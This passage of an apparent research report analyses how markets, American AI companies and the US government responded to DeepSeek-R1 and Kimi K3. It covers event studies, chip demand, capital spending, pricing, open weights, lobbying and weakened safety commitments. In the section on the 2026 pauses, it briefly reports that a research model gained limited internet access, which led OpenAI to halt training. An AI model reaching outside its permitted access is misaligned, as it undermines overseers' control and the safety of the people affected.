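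Taboga's figures are price changes without this adjustment, and he warns against treating them as the effect of R1. Other news may have added to the falls or reduced them, so R1's own effect could be smaller or larger than the figures. An event study would improve on them, but it would still attribute to R1 any other news that specifically affected AI companies on the same days. Subtracting the market return would also make Nvidia's abnormal return look slightly smaller, because Nvidia had been the world's most valuable company the week before and its own fall pulled the index down.

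The event is also hard to date. R1's scores and prices were public from 20 January, and if the market had absorbed the news at once, it would have moved on the 21st. Researchers who choose 27 January because prices fell that day are sure to find a large fall, but those who use only the days around the release will miss it. A longer window avoids both problems but includes more unrelated news, starting with Trump's inauguration on the day of R1's release (Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues, 2026, *Deepseek's Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*).

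R1 is by far the most plausible cause of the falls in chip and power companies' shares on 27 January. A general fear about interest rates would not have made Nvidia's shares fall 17% while the Dow rose. The smaller falls in the broad indexes are harder to attribute.

### The formal event studies

The most thorough event study of R1 is *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a working paper from Singapore Management University. It is mainly about companies that might use generative AI, such as banks, retailers and publishers. Zhao argued that they would benefit from a cheap model they could run on their own computers, without sending confidential data to a supplier.

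Zhao found that American companies exposed to generative AI did about 1.2% better than others in the same industry over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. Zhao searched the transcripts of 3,474 companies' 2023 and 2024 earnings calls for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and counted the 733 companies that had used any such term as exposed. The 1.2% is a difference in total abnormal returns, which adjust for the market and for the usual differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The comparison also controls for characteristics such as profitability and research spending. The advantage was larger among small and young companies, which have less money for AI projects, and among those with more research to protect.

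Several checks support this result. Companies that had discussed only older kinds of AI showed no significant gain, and neither did companies that had talked about tariffs, another prominent subject that month. The exposed companies' advantage continued to grow over the following month, so it was not a brief overreaction. In later earnings calls, the exposed companies were more likely to discuss using DeepSeek or similar open models.

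The study's main weakness is that it measures all 3,474 companies over the same six days. Companies that talk about generative AI probably resemble one another in other ways, and their shares may rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to R1. Zhao's statistical test mostly treats them as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 2.63 in the fullest version, above the usual significance threshold of about 2. Zhao found no significant gap in the six trading days before the event, but comparing the event with dozens of ordinary weeks would have been a better test.

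Zhao also converted the 1.2% into a gain of $200.4 billion by multiplying it by the exposed companies' total value of $16.7 trillion. That figure is probably too high, because the 1.2% is an average that weights all companies equally. The effect was stronger among small companies, but the largest companies make up most of the $16.7 trillion.

Zhao examined AI suppliers separately and found an average abnormal return of −4.6% over the same six days. This group combines seven large companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Apple, with the computer and electronics industries. Some buy AI chips and others sell them, so the average is a poor measure of what investors thought about chip demand.

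To avoid relying on a single week, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied many releases in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They first measured which companies' shares tend to rise when AI use grows, and found retailers among the most positively exposed. Around the release of new models from frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other common influences on share prices. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant, and neither figure isolates the effect of R1. But both fit Zhao's finding that better models raise the value of companies able to use them.

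The evidence on chip companies is more limited. *Silicon Disruption*, a 2025 conference paper, found a significant negative reaction among American semiconductor shares, and a stronger one among specialised AI companies than among large ones. This finding adds little to the raw prices, because a 9% fall across a whole industry in one day is extraordinary even without a statistical model.

*Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* (Li, 2025) studied 152 AI-related companies listed on mainland Chinese exchanges. Li used 120 earlier trading days to estimate how their shares usually moved relative to the CSI 300 index of large companies. From the release to ten trading days later, their cumulative abnormal return averaged 5.9%. The average was 15.1% for the 38 companies that supplied computing power and 4.9% for the 99 that sold AI applications.

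These results are much less reliable than they look. Li counted every company once for each day in the window, turning 152 companies into 1,672 observations, which inflates the t-statistics roughly threefold. When Li used the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, the gain shrank from 5.9% to 1.1%. Counting each company once would reduce that result's t-statistic from 3.0 to about 0.9, far from significant. Li concluded that the choice of index did not change the direction of the results, but over twenty days, switching to the CSI 1000 turned an average gain of 3.6% into a loss of 4.2%. The windows also run into February, so the results may partly reflect the new American tariffs on China.

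Zhao found that exposed companies benefited more in China than in the United States, which gives some support to the idea that R1 raised Chinese share prices. The finding is not specific to Chinese chip suppliers.

### A harder race or fewer chips

In the simplest contest model, a leader who had felt far ahead spends more when a rival draws close. If investors had mainly expected R1 to set off a harder race, they should have expected American companies to buy more chips and electricity. Nvidia would profit from such a race whoever won. If investors had mainly concluded that good models needed less computing, they should have sold chip and power shares and favored companies that buy chips.

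| Companies | Harder race | Less computing needed | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | up | down | Nvidia −17.0% |
| Power producers | up | down | Vistra −28%, Constellation −21% |
| Large buyers of chips | down | up | Meta +1.9%, Amazon +0.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Alphabet −4.2% |

The moves in chip and power shares clearly support the second explanation. The buyers are a mixed group, but R1 also competed with some of their products, which would offset the benefit of lower costs. Meta may have gained most because it gave away its own models and made its money from advertising, so a free rival took little revenue from it.

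Press reports at the time offered both explanations. Early on 27 January, Fortune reported questions about America's technological dominance and doubts about the high valuations of companies like Nvidia. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) described worries about Western dominance in AI and also reported that R1 could do advanced work without the most advanced chips. Taboga, citing market commentary, attributes part of the fall to DeepSeek's claimed training costs, which were much lower than investors had assumed when forecasting chip sales.

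A narrower US–China gap could still have contributed to Nvidia's fall. Contest models predict that both sides spend less when a follower can copy the leader cheaply. Investors may also have expected the US government to respond by further restricting Nvidia's sales to China. The fall therefore shows that any gains investors expected from extra chip demand in a more intense race were smaller than the losses they expected for other reasons, not that they ignored the gap.

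### Cheaper AI and total demand

Some people argued straight away that cheaper AI would increase chip sales. Semafor pointed out that customers already wanted more AI than anyone could supply. If DeepSeek's model proved the best for the job, large cloud companies would offer it themselves and would still need billions of dollars of equipment to run it.

The general form of this argument is the *Jevons paradox*, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Whether it applies depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose the computing needed for each answer and its price both halve. If customers then ask for three times as many answers, total computing rises by half. If they ask for one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. More generally, if the computing and price per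 answer both fall by a factor of *k* and use rises by a factor of *k* to the power ε, total computing changes by a factor of *k* to the power (ε − 1). It rises only if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than 1.

Nvidia's sales rose. Taboga gives its revenue as $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same period a year later. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It expected about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

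AI use grew even faster. Taboga estimated weekly traffic, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. He separated out the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
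| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 109-fold in eighteen months, while use of the four companies' closed models grew 39-fold. Those models' share barely changed in the year after R1 and then dropped steeply in the first half of 2026, so developers' move to other models was not a quick response to R1.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's tokens and attracts more expert users than average. They estimate its traffic at about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, whereas Taboga's July figure works out at about 250 trillion. Either traffic more than doubled in two months or the two figures were counted differently. Token use is clearly growing, though, and Google alone reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026.

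Taboga calls this the "Jevons paradox in practice". That claim is stronger than the evidence, because models also got better and people began to use them as *agents*, which consume many tokens as they work through long tasks by calling other software. Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Falling prices caused only part of that growth. Nvidia's revenue also includes chips that companies bought to train new models and to keep up with competitors, which has little to do with how many answers customers wanted.

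These figures rule out the most pessimistic forecast of January 2025, that cheaper models would leave the industry with too many chips within a year or two. Companies did not behave as if they had a fixed goal that they could now reach for less money. But chip sales could have risen because companies expected a bigger reward for winning or because they faced closer competition, and revenue alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

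### The comparison with Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, investors learned more about how close Chinese AI was to American AI, but very little about costs. If they had sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because a Chinese company had caught up, they would have had the same reason to sell again.

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount in both episodes. The table compares the moves in individual shares with the move in the Nasdaq 100. This is a crude substitute for an event study and amounts to assuming that each share normally moves one for one with the index. The R1 period covers one trading day, and the K3 period covers two, from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

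| | R1: change | R1: compared with Nasdaq 100 | K3: change | K3: compared with Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | 0 | −3.1% | 0 |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −14.0 points | −4.6% | −1.5 points |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −6.1 points | −5.8% | −2.7 points |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −1.2 points | −6.5% | −3.4 points |
| Meta | +1.9% | +4.9 points | −5.2% | −2.1 points |
| Amazon | +0.2% | +3.2 points | −3.0% | +0.1 points |
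| Microsoft | −2.1% | +0.9 points | −0.5% | +2.6 points |

Nvidia underperformed the Nasdaq 100 by 14 percentage points after R1 and by 1.5 points after K3. Alphabet and Meta, which develop their own models, did worse than Nvidia in July 2026. These moves are roughly consistent with R1 changing investors' views of how much computing AI requires and K3 increasing competition for companies that make models.

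Other Chinese developers had the largest losses in July. Zhipu AI lost 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3's release, and the company had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga concludes that investors saw K3 as one more supplier at existing prices, and that it hurt companies whose main product was a similar model.

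Part of the apparent shift in losses from American chip makers to Chinese developers between the two episodes may reflect which companies were publicly traded at the time. Taboga has no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, so it is unknown how their shares would have responded to R1.

The July period also contained more unrelated news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, but in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip companies and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. TechTimes ignored both factors in a headline, cited by Taboga, that attributed a $3.3 trillion fall in the value of chip shares to K3. Because of the other news, it is uncertain even whether K3 raised or lowered Nvidia's share price.

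By July 2026, investors had watched chip sales grow for eighteen months after R1, so even a very cheap model might have worried them less than R1 had. They had also seen several strong Chinese models. Share prices respond to surprises, and another Chinese model near the frontier was less surprising than the first. The small reaction in July therefore doesn't establish that a closer race matters little to Nvidia, though it is consistent with that idea. Neither episode suggests that investors expected a closer race to raise chip sales overall, because Nvidia did worse than the Nasdaq 100 both times.

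### Share prices and beliefs about China

The Tufts article identifies chip demand as the main fear behind the selling on 27 January, though it also says that R1 "spurred fears that America's AI lead might disappear". The fall is therefore a poor measure of how far investors thought the American lead had shrunk. Price movements support the article's judgement. Investors sold companies that profit from building data centres, while several of the American companies competing most directly with Chinese developers beat the Nasdaq 100. CME Group also reported that investors moved heavily into US government bonds that day, so they were not fleeing American assets in general.

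Chinese share prices are more direct evidence of what investors believed about China's standing. The gains at Alibaba and Tencent on 27 January suggest that investors came to think somewhat better of Chinese AI, as does Zhao's finding on companies that use it. Li found that Chinese suppliers of computing power gained more than application companies did. If this result holds up, it is especially interesting, because a belief that AI needs less computing should have hurt the suppliers as it hurt Nvidia. Investors may have expected China's AI industry to grow fast enough to make up for cheaper models, or to buy more Chinese equipment.

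The capability gap is hard to estimate from such gains. *Tech stock performance around the globe* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, found that advances in AI do not fully explain why American and Chinese technology shares have performed so differently in recent years. Earnings prospects, regulation and the extra return investors demand for risk also matter, and each can change while the gap between the best models stays the same.

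OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all central to the race, also had no publicly traded shares in January 2025. By July 2026 traders could bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic through contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, and these fell 5.0% and 1.8% respectively around K3's release. Taboga warns that thin trading may make such contracts unreliable. They are still the closest thing to a market estimate of what a Chinese rival costs the leading American developers, and no equivalent exists for R1.

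## How American AI companies responded

The companies that buy the most AI chips still planned to buy more after investors sold off chip shares. By 6 February 2025, ten days after the sell-off, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had all told shareholders that their spending would rise. OpenAI had promised to bring releases forward, launched a cheaper reasoning model and begun to reconsider keeping its models closed. Companies settle budgets and release dates months ahead, so these moves were not necessarily responses to DeepSeek. Changes to plans made before R1 came out on 20 January would be better evidence of a response.

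### Capital expenditure

The table shows the four companies' *capital expenditure*, which is mostly on data centres and chips, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Said before R1 about 2025 | Said just after the sell-off | Spent in 2025 | Outlook for 2026, as of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (years to June) | 56 | 80 on AI data centres alone | about 88 | 88 | 72 already spent in the first half |
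| Meta | 39 | significant growth | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | growth, but slower than in 2024 | 75 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | 83 | more than in 2024 | about 105 | 131 | about 200 |

The statements from before R1 come from earnings calls in late October 2024 and, for Microsoft, from a post by its president, Brad Smith, on 3 January 2025. The figures of 88 and 105 assume that Microsoft and Amazon kept spending at the rate of their latest quarter, as their executives said they roughly would.

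The first spending plans after R1 look much like the earlier ones. Alphabet's $75 billion was a 43% increase, which fits its October forecast that growth would be slower than 2024's 63%. Meta announced its range on Friday 24 January, four days after R1's release, and *Zuckerberg sees Meta 2025 Capex at $60bn to $65bn in 2025* (2025) noted that analysts had expected only $51.3 billion. Although Meta could in principle have been reacting to R1, a budget of that size depends on sites, power supplies and chip orders that take far longer than four days to arrange. Meta (2025) repeated the range on 29 January, after the sell-off, and said that most of the money would go to its core business. Much of the total was therefore for social networks and advertising, which have little to do with competing with DeepSeek.

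Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together spent about $295 billion in 2025, some 21% more than they had indicated just after the sell-off, and planned to spend about $505 billion in 2026. Any effect R1 had on capital expenditure should be part of that 2025 overshoot, but the reasons given at the time were different. Meta raised its forecast to as much as $72 billion on 30 April. *Meta's capex inflation* (Oreskovic, 2025) attributed the increase to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's appetite for AI and to President Trump's tariffs. Where tariffs raised equipment prices, Meta was paying more without getting more computing. Alphabet first raised its forecast in July, citing demand from cloud customers.

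### What executives told shareholders

Analysts asked about DeepSeek on the earnings calls. On Meta's call, Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early" to know what R1 meant for infrastructure spending (Meta, 2025). He expected Meta to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. He also pointed out that reasoning models use more computing each time they answer, so cheaper training need not mean fewer chips, and that Meta had billions of users to serve. He still thought heavy spending on infrastructure would prove an advantage, but said Meta might "learn otherwise at some point".

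Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said DeepSeek had "some real innovations" and called its model good news for a company that sells cloud services and PC software, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings*. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai praised DeepSeek's "tremendous team", Data Center Dynamics reported, but claimed that its models were less efficient than Google's Gemini, according to CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings*. Pichai justified Alphabet's planned $75 billion in spending by arguing that the cost of using AI would keep falling and make more uses practical. RTÉ quoted him as saying, "The opportunity space is as big as it comes". Amazon's Andy Jassy made much the same argument on 6 February.

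The executives responded to the news of DeepSeek's low costs with the Jevons argument, that cheaper AI would increase total demand. They made little use of the news that a Chinese company was close behind. Zuckerberg mentioned national advantage, but to support Meta's open models rather than its budget. All of them were defending spending plans that shareholders had begun to doubt, so their explanations are weak evidence of their real motives. Still, they could easily have cited a close Chinese rival as another reason to spend more.

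### Other reasons to spend

Rising demand gave companies that were short of capacity a reason to build more, regardless of what their rivals did. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the February call that the company had ended 2024 with "more demand than we had available capacity", and Data Center Dynamics noted that Microsoft had reported similar constraints.

Competition among American companies also mattered, most visibly at Meta. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and in June Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's founder to lead its AI work. When Meta forecast capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for 2026, Goldman (2026) described it as racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not include DeepSeek among those rivals.

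The size of the increase is also evidence against R1 as its cause. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as they had in 2024. In the two-player lottery contest, even eliminating a leader's fourfold advantage raises spending by only 56%, and when several equal leaders face one more rival, each spends slightly less. Contest models are a poor guide to magnitudes, but a threefold rise is much easier to explain if the companies came to think the prize was worth far more. R1 may have contributed to that belief by showing that reasoning models could be cheap enough for mass use, in which case the US–China gap would have had little to do with its effect on spending.

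### Stargate

At the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. It was the largest announcement of that month, but it came six days before the sell-off, too early to be a response to it. The plan was also much older than R1. The Information had reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began that year.

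Mercer and colleagues mention speculation that DeepSeek timed R1 to spoil the Stargate announcement or Trump's inauguration. To target Stargate, DeepSeek would have had to know about the announcement in advance. They also suggest that DeepSeek may simply have wanted to finish before the Chinese New Year.

In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, the Stargate partners named five more sites and said they were ahead of schedule. No public evidence connects this acceleration to R1.

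### Release dates

On the evening of the sell-off, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive in a post and wrote, "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). His post is the clearest statement by any American executive that R1 would make a company move faster.

Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science. The timing suggests that OpenAI was not reacting to DeepSeek, although Mercer and colleagues wrote that it released the model "in response". Quartz reported in December, when OpenAI previewed o3-mini, that the company planned to launch it around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman said that the model was finished and would come out in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning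 AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later.

Competition with DeepSeek's app, which was already offering the reasoning model R1 for free, may have influenced who could use o3-mini and how much, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason. According to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, Altman promised free users access on about 23 January and promised Plus subscribers 100 queries a day on 26 January. At the launch, OpenAI (2025) gave Plus subscribers 150 a day and let free users try a reasoning model for the first time.

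The more capable o3 arrived later than planned. In December OpenAI had said o3 would follow o3-mini shortly. In February Altman said the company would not release o3 separately, then changed his mind, and it came out on 16 April. If OpenAI brought any release forward, it was most likely Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, which launched on 2 February. But OpenAI had not published a date for it. Mercer and colleagues noted speculation that R1 might make OpenAI rush its next release, but thought it was too early to tell.

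Taboga reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, and that it overtook K3 and led the Artificial Analysis index. Google also introduced new models after K3's launch, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was unusually fast and efficient for its ability. Training a frontier model takes months, so neither company can have built these models in response to K3, and at most they changed the release dates.

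Taboga found no public evidence for some commentators' suggestion that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve to answer Chinese launches. Companies do have models before they release them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But American laboratories now release models so often that any Chinese launch is likely to be followed soon by an American one. Showing that K3 changed the timing would require the release schedules from before 16 July, which no one has published for these models.

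K3's launch also gave some support to Zuckerberg's bet on infrastructure. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

### Prices

If R1 had started a price war, American prices should have fallen towards DeepSeek's and stayed there. The table gives prices per million tokens for some of the main models.

| Model | Date | Input | Output |
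|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | January 2025 | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| OpenAI o3 after a price cut | June 2025 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |

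OpenAI's prices fell steeply in the seven months after R1. Its o3-mini model roughly matched o1 in technical subjects and cost developers 7% as much, though that was still twice R1's price. Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February that OpenAI had cut prices twice in recent days, but they didn't say which prices.

But prices were already falling before R1. When OpenAI announced o3-mini, it said it had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4 in March 2023, which is about a fivefold fall each year. The 80% cut to o3 came almost five months after R1, when Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro for $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Competition from Google is at least as likely to have caused that cut as competition from DeepSeek.

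By July 2026 the best American models cost several times as much as GPT-5 had. Their developers evidently did not feel obliged to match Chinese prices, and for a long time they had little need to. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80% of the traffic despite costing an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. Some customers did leave, including Lindy, an American start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

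### Visible reasoning

The change that R1 most probably caused was a small increase in how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI had shown only summaries, and it had threatened to ban people who tried to extract the rest. By early February, Mercer and colleagues were reporting growing pressure on OpenAI to show more, as DeepSeek did. Within days, the company began to show a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning.

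*OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) presented OpenAI's decision to show more of o3-mini's reasoning as a reaction to R1. OpenAI, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, said that users found it easier to trust answers when they could follow the reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, because R1 had just shown many people what visible reasoning looked like. The timing supports Jackson's explanation, since OpenAI had resisted the change for over four months and then made it less than two weeks after DeepSeek's app reached the top of the App Store.

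OpenAI kept the raw reasoning hidden and showed users a version rewritten to simplify it, remove anything unsafe and translate it into the user's language. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had written on Reddit that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but that users wanted to see it. The rewritten version was closer to what DeepSeek offered, but withheld the text that would be most useful for training a competing model.

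### Open weights

On 31 January, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also reports his caveats that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy was not its highest priority. Asked about DeepSeek in the same session, he said OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years".

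Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, Goldman (2025) asked people in the industry about the decision. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks did not see it as a big reaction to DeepSeek. Businesses such as banks wanted models they could run without sending customer data elsewhere, and OpenAI had nothing to sell them. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, added that an open model would let OpenAI handle the parts of a project that had to run on the customer's own machines. OpenAI was also targeting Meta, whose Llama licence excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users. Altman mocked that restriction when he announced the plan.

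OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) reported that these were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) discussed the release alongside the many Chinese open models that had followed R1.

Altman then confirmed the connection at a dinner with reporters that month, saying that without an OpenAI release "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models". Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, quotes him as saying that this was not the only factor but "loomed large". No other American decision has such direct evidence of a link to Chinese competition. Altman was explaining the decision after the fact, and keeping the world from relying on Chinese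 models is a more flattering motive than filling a gap in OpenAI's product range. But his account fits the sequence of events, from his first doubts in the week of the sell-off to the release six months later.

The competition in this case was over whose models developers build on, not over who had the most capable model. OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed when it released the model two days after gpt-oss. Rao had predicted this, since an open model good enough to replace OpenAI's paid ones would have cost it revenue.

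Taboga also lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the open-weight models that American companies released after R1. Both families already existed in 2024, so new versions do not show a change of policy. Meta, by contrast, became more cautious about open releases. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that the news about DeepSeek "only strengthened our conviction" that the world's open-source standard should be American, but by the end of July he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

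### What companies asked of government

OpenAI used R1 most explicitly in lobbying the US government. On 13 March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan, a national strategy the Trump administration was preparing. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It described DeepSeek as state-controlled and likened it to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

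OpenAI then asked for several policies that would help it commercially. It wanted relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also wanted support for building data centres and power supplies, wider use of AI by federal agencies, and export rules that would help American AI spread abroad. On copyright, it argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on anything while American companies cannot rely on fair use.

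Most of these requests predated R1, which gave the companies a vivid new example to cite. In an economic blueprint published on 13 January 2025, a week before R1, OpenAI argued that $175 billion of investment would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it. Microsoft's Smith had also cited Chinese competition in his post of 3 January. A company seeking help benefits from presenting its rival as alarmingly close, so OpenAI's submission is poor evidence of how large it thought the gap was. Its private estimate to officials of four to six months is probably a better guide.

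The companies did not all want the same policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used R1 to argue for stricter chip controls, while Altman said in August 2025 that export controls alone were probably not a reliable solution. By then, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had defended the company's use of both open and closed models. In a post quoted in Goldman's article on the open-source decision, he wrote that open models would spread democratic AI and closed ones would protect America's strategic advantage.

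In January 2026, a year after R1, OpenAI wrote that the AI race had become "complex and challenging to forecast" and that another "seismic shock" might come from China, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*.

After Kimi K3, many American companies lobbied against restricting Chinese models. Taboga describes an open letter of 24 July 2026 in which Nvidia, most of the American AI laboratories and many other technology companies warned that blanket bans on Chinese models would deny Western firms cheap AI, weaken competition and slow adoption. Nvidia had an obvious interest because it sells chips to people who run open models. It is more surprising that the laboratories signed, since they compete with Chinese models and would have been expected to support the bans if they mainly wanted to hinder their rivals.

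### Testing and safety policies

Several of the race models predict that companies will take less care when a rival is close. The evidence from the months after R1 offers some support for this prediction, but very little of it concerns China.

OpenAI said it had assessed o3-mini's risks in the same way as o1's, and it had invited outside safety researchers to test the model in December, before R1's release. Deep Research looks more hurried, since OpenAI published its safety report more than three weeks after the launch. In the most serious report, from April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. They blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals. Similar complaints predate R1. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI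 had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week.

Companies also changed their written policies. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". In April OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision before R1, and neither Google nor OpenAI mentioned DeepSeek. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 than to its earlier models, but in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, partly because competitors would carry on.

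Competition seems to have weakened some commitments, but the only evidence linking this to R1 is the timing. The companies were under pressure from one another before DeepSeek became well known, and that pressure would also explain the changes.

### The pauses of 2026

In late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed their work on frontier models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also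 stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The best Chinese models were then about four to six months behind on most published measures. Six weeks is roughly a quarter to a third of that lead, and OpenAI's eleven days are less than a tenth. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the precautions a leader can take are proportional to its lead, so one would expect pauses like these from companies that believed they were months ahead.

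The problem with this explanation is that the companies' closest rivals were American. In November 2026 the best AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. The model predicts that companies in such a close race have almost no room for safety, however far behind the Chinese companies are. Either small leads were less decisive than the model assumes, or the companies feared an accident enough to accept some risk of losing ground.

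A third possibility is that the delays did them little harm. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that its six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If Anthropic expected something similar, it could delay the training run without losing much of its position, and the decision is weaker evidence of how it would behave if caution set it back further.

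## How the US government responded

President Trump first commented on DeepSeek on 27 January 2025, the day technology shares fell. He told House Republicans that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries", according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*. He added that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development", since companies might not have to spend so many billions. Meyer (2025) thought R1 had surprised the administration, as it had investors. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI safety, as he had done on 20 January.

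Both men talked about competing harder, and neither announced new restrictions on China. Over the next two years the administration consistently tried to speed up American AI, but it alternated between hindering China and easing restrictions. It stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and agreed to sales of a much more powerful chip in December. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

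### The controls already in force

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Nvidia has designed chips that fall just below the limits, and the bureau has since tightened the limits.

| Nvidia chip | Description | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | leading chip of 2023 and 2024 | never legal |
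| H800 | H100 with slower links between chips | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | much slower chip with fast memory | legal until April 2025, licensed from July 2025 |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | licensed case by case from January 2026 |
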